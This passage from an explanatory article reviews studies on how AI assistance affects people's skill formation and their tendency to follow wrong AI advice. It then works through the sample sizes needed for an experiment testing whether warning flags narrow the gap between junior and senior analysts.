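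The group without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience. But only four participants had one to three years' experience, too few to tell whether AI hinders juniors' learning more than seniors'. All participants were also new to this library, and they took the quiz right after the tasks.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found weaker evidence of the same problem. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles without AI before and after a practice phase, in which some participants could give up a small or larger number of points for hints that were always right. People without access to hints improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.32 for those whose hints took fewer points. That difference could easily be due to chance (two-sided p of about 0.2).

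In a model that adjusted for initial ability, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for a hint improved more, but the number of hints they asked for made no clear difference. An interface that sends junior analysts to the logs before showing them the AI's summary might therefore help them learn as well as catch errors, though Wu and colleagues did not test one.

In their results, people who used hints performed about 6% better in the practice phase than they later did alone. A manager who judges junior analysts by their AI-assisted work could therefore stop reviewing that work too soon.

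Learning may also depend on working conditions. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises a theoretical paper on managers. According to the theory, time pressure makes people use AI as a shortcut, while having to justify their decisions encourages them to think. If this applies to security teams, a junior analyst with six minutes for each alert is in a poor position to learn.

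Most studies of the expertise gap compare today's juniors with seniors who learned the work before these tools existed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption show much more about how people use existing skills than about how they form new ones. If today's juniors learn less, the seniors of 2036 may be easier to mislead than today's seniors, and the gap could narrow even if juniors do not improve.

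Current senior analysts could also lose skill. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which the detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become routine. The study was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop.

### The missing experiment

To test whether flags narrow the gap, researchers could show juniors and seniors the same AI reports and randomly assign half of each group to see flags. They would need to include both correct and wrong advice, with some errors that the flags miss, to find out whether people were just becoming more sceptical of everything. They should also decide in advance whether to measure the gap as a difference in points or as a ratio.

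Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap, and people follow about 30% of wrong advice. The number of independent judgements in each of the four groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.10² ≈ 660

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 4 reflects the sampling error that each of the four groups adds. In total, the experiment needs about 2,640 judgements, four times as many as it would take just to detect a 10-point gap between juniors and seniors. This helps explain why researchers have found gaps but have little evidence on what changes them.

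Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are generally more trusting than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of total variation that comes from these lasting differences between people. If it is 0.05 and each person judges 40 cases, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95. Each group then needs about 1,950 judgements, or 49 people.

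All 40 of those cases must contain wrong advice, because the error rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow. If each person saw only 12 such cases, as in the mammography experiment, each group would need 86 people.

Studies so far have been much smaller, in people or in cases:

| Study | Less experienced | More experienced | Cases with wrong advice per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm scans | 3 | 3 | 10 |
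| Breast-imaging reports | 10 | 10 | 7 or 8 |
| Mammograms | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Forearm fractures | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Eardrum photographs | 73 | 34 | 3 |
| Aircraft, easier rounds | 702 | 236 | About 1 |
| **Needed** | **98** | **98** | **40** |

(For studies with more than two levels of experience, the table shows the lowest and highest.)

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues call for larger studies at several institutions to confirm the large difference they found between early-stage and advanced residents. If researchers split 20 similar residents into four groups of five and gave each resident 40 cases with wrong advice, they could reliably detect only changes of about 31 points or more, which is larger than many of the gaps in this field.

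Recruiting 196 professionals is difficult but possible, since one of the chest X-ray experiments described earlier had 227 radiologists. The study would need fewer people if each person judged 40 cases with flags and 40 without. If flags affected everyone at the same level of experience equally, 16 juniors and 16 seniors would be enough. If the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the study would need 32 of each. However, seeing the flags might teach people what to look for and improve their results on the cases without them. And if the AI were wrong on one alert in five, each analyst would have to work through 400 alerts to see 80 wrong ones, which would take five full shifts at 80 alerts a shift.
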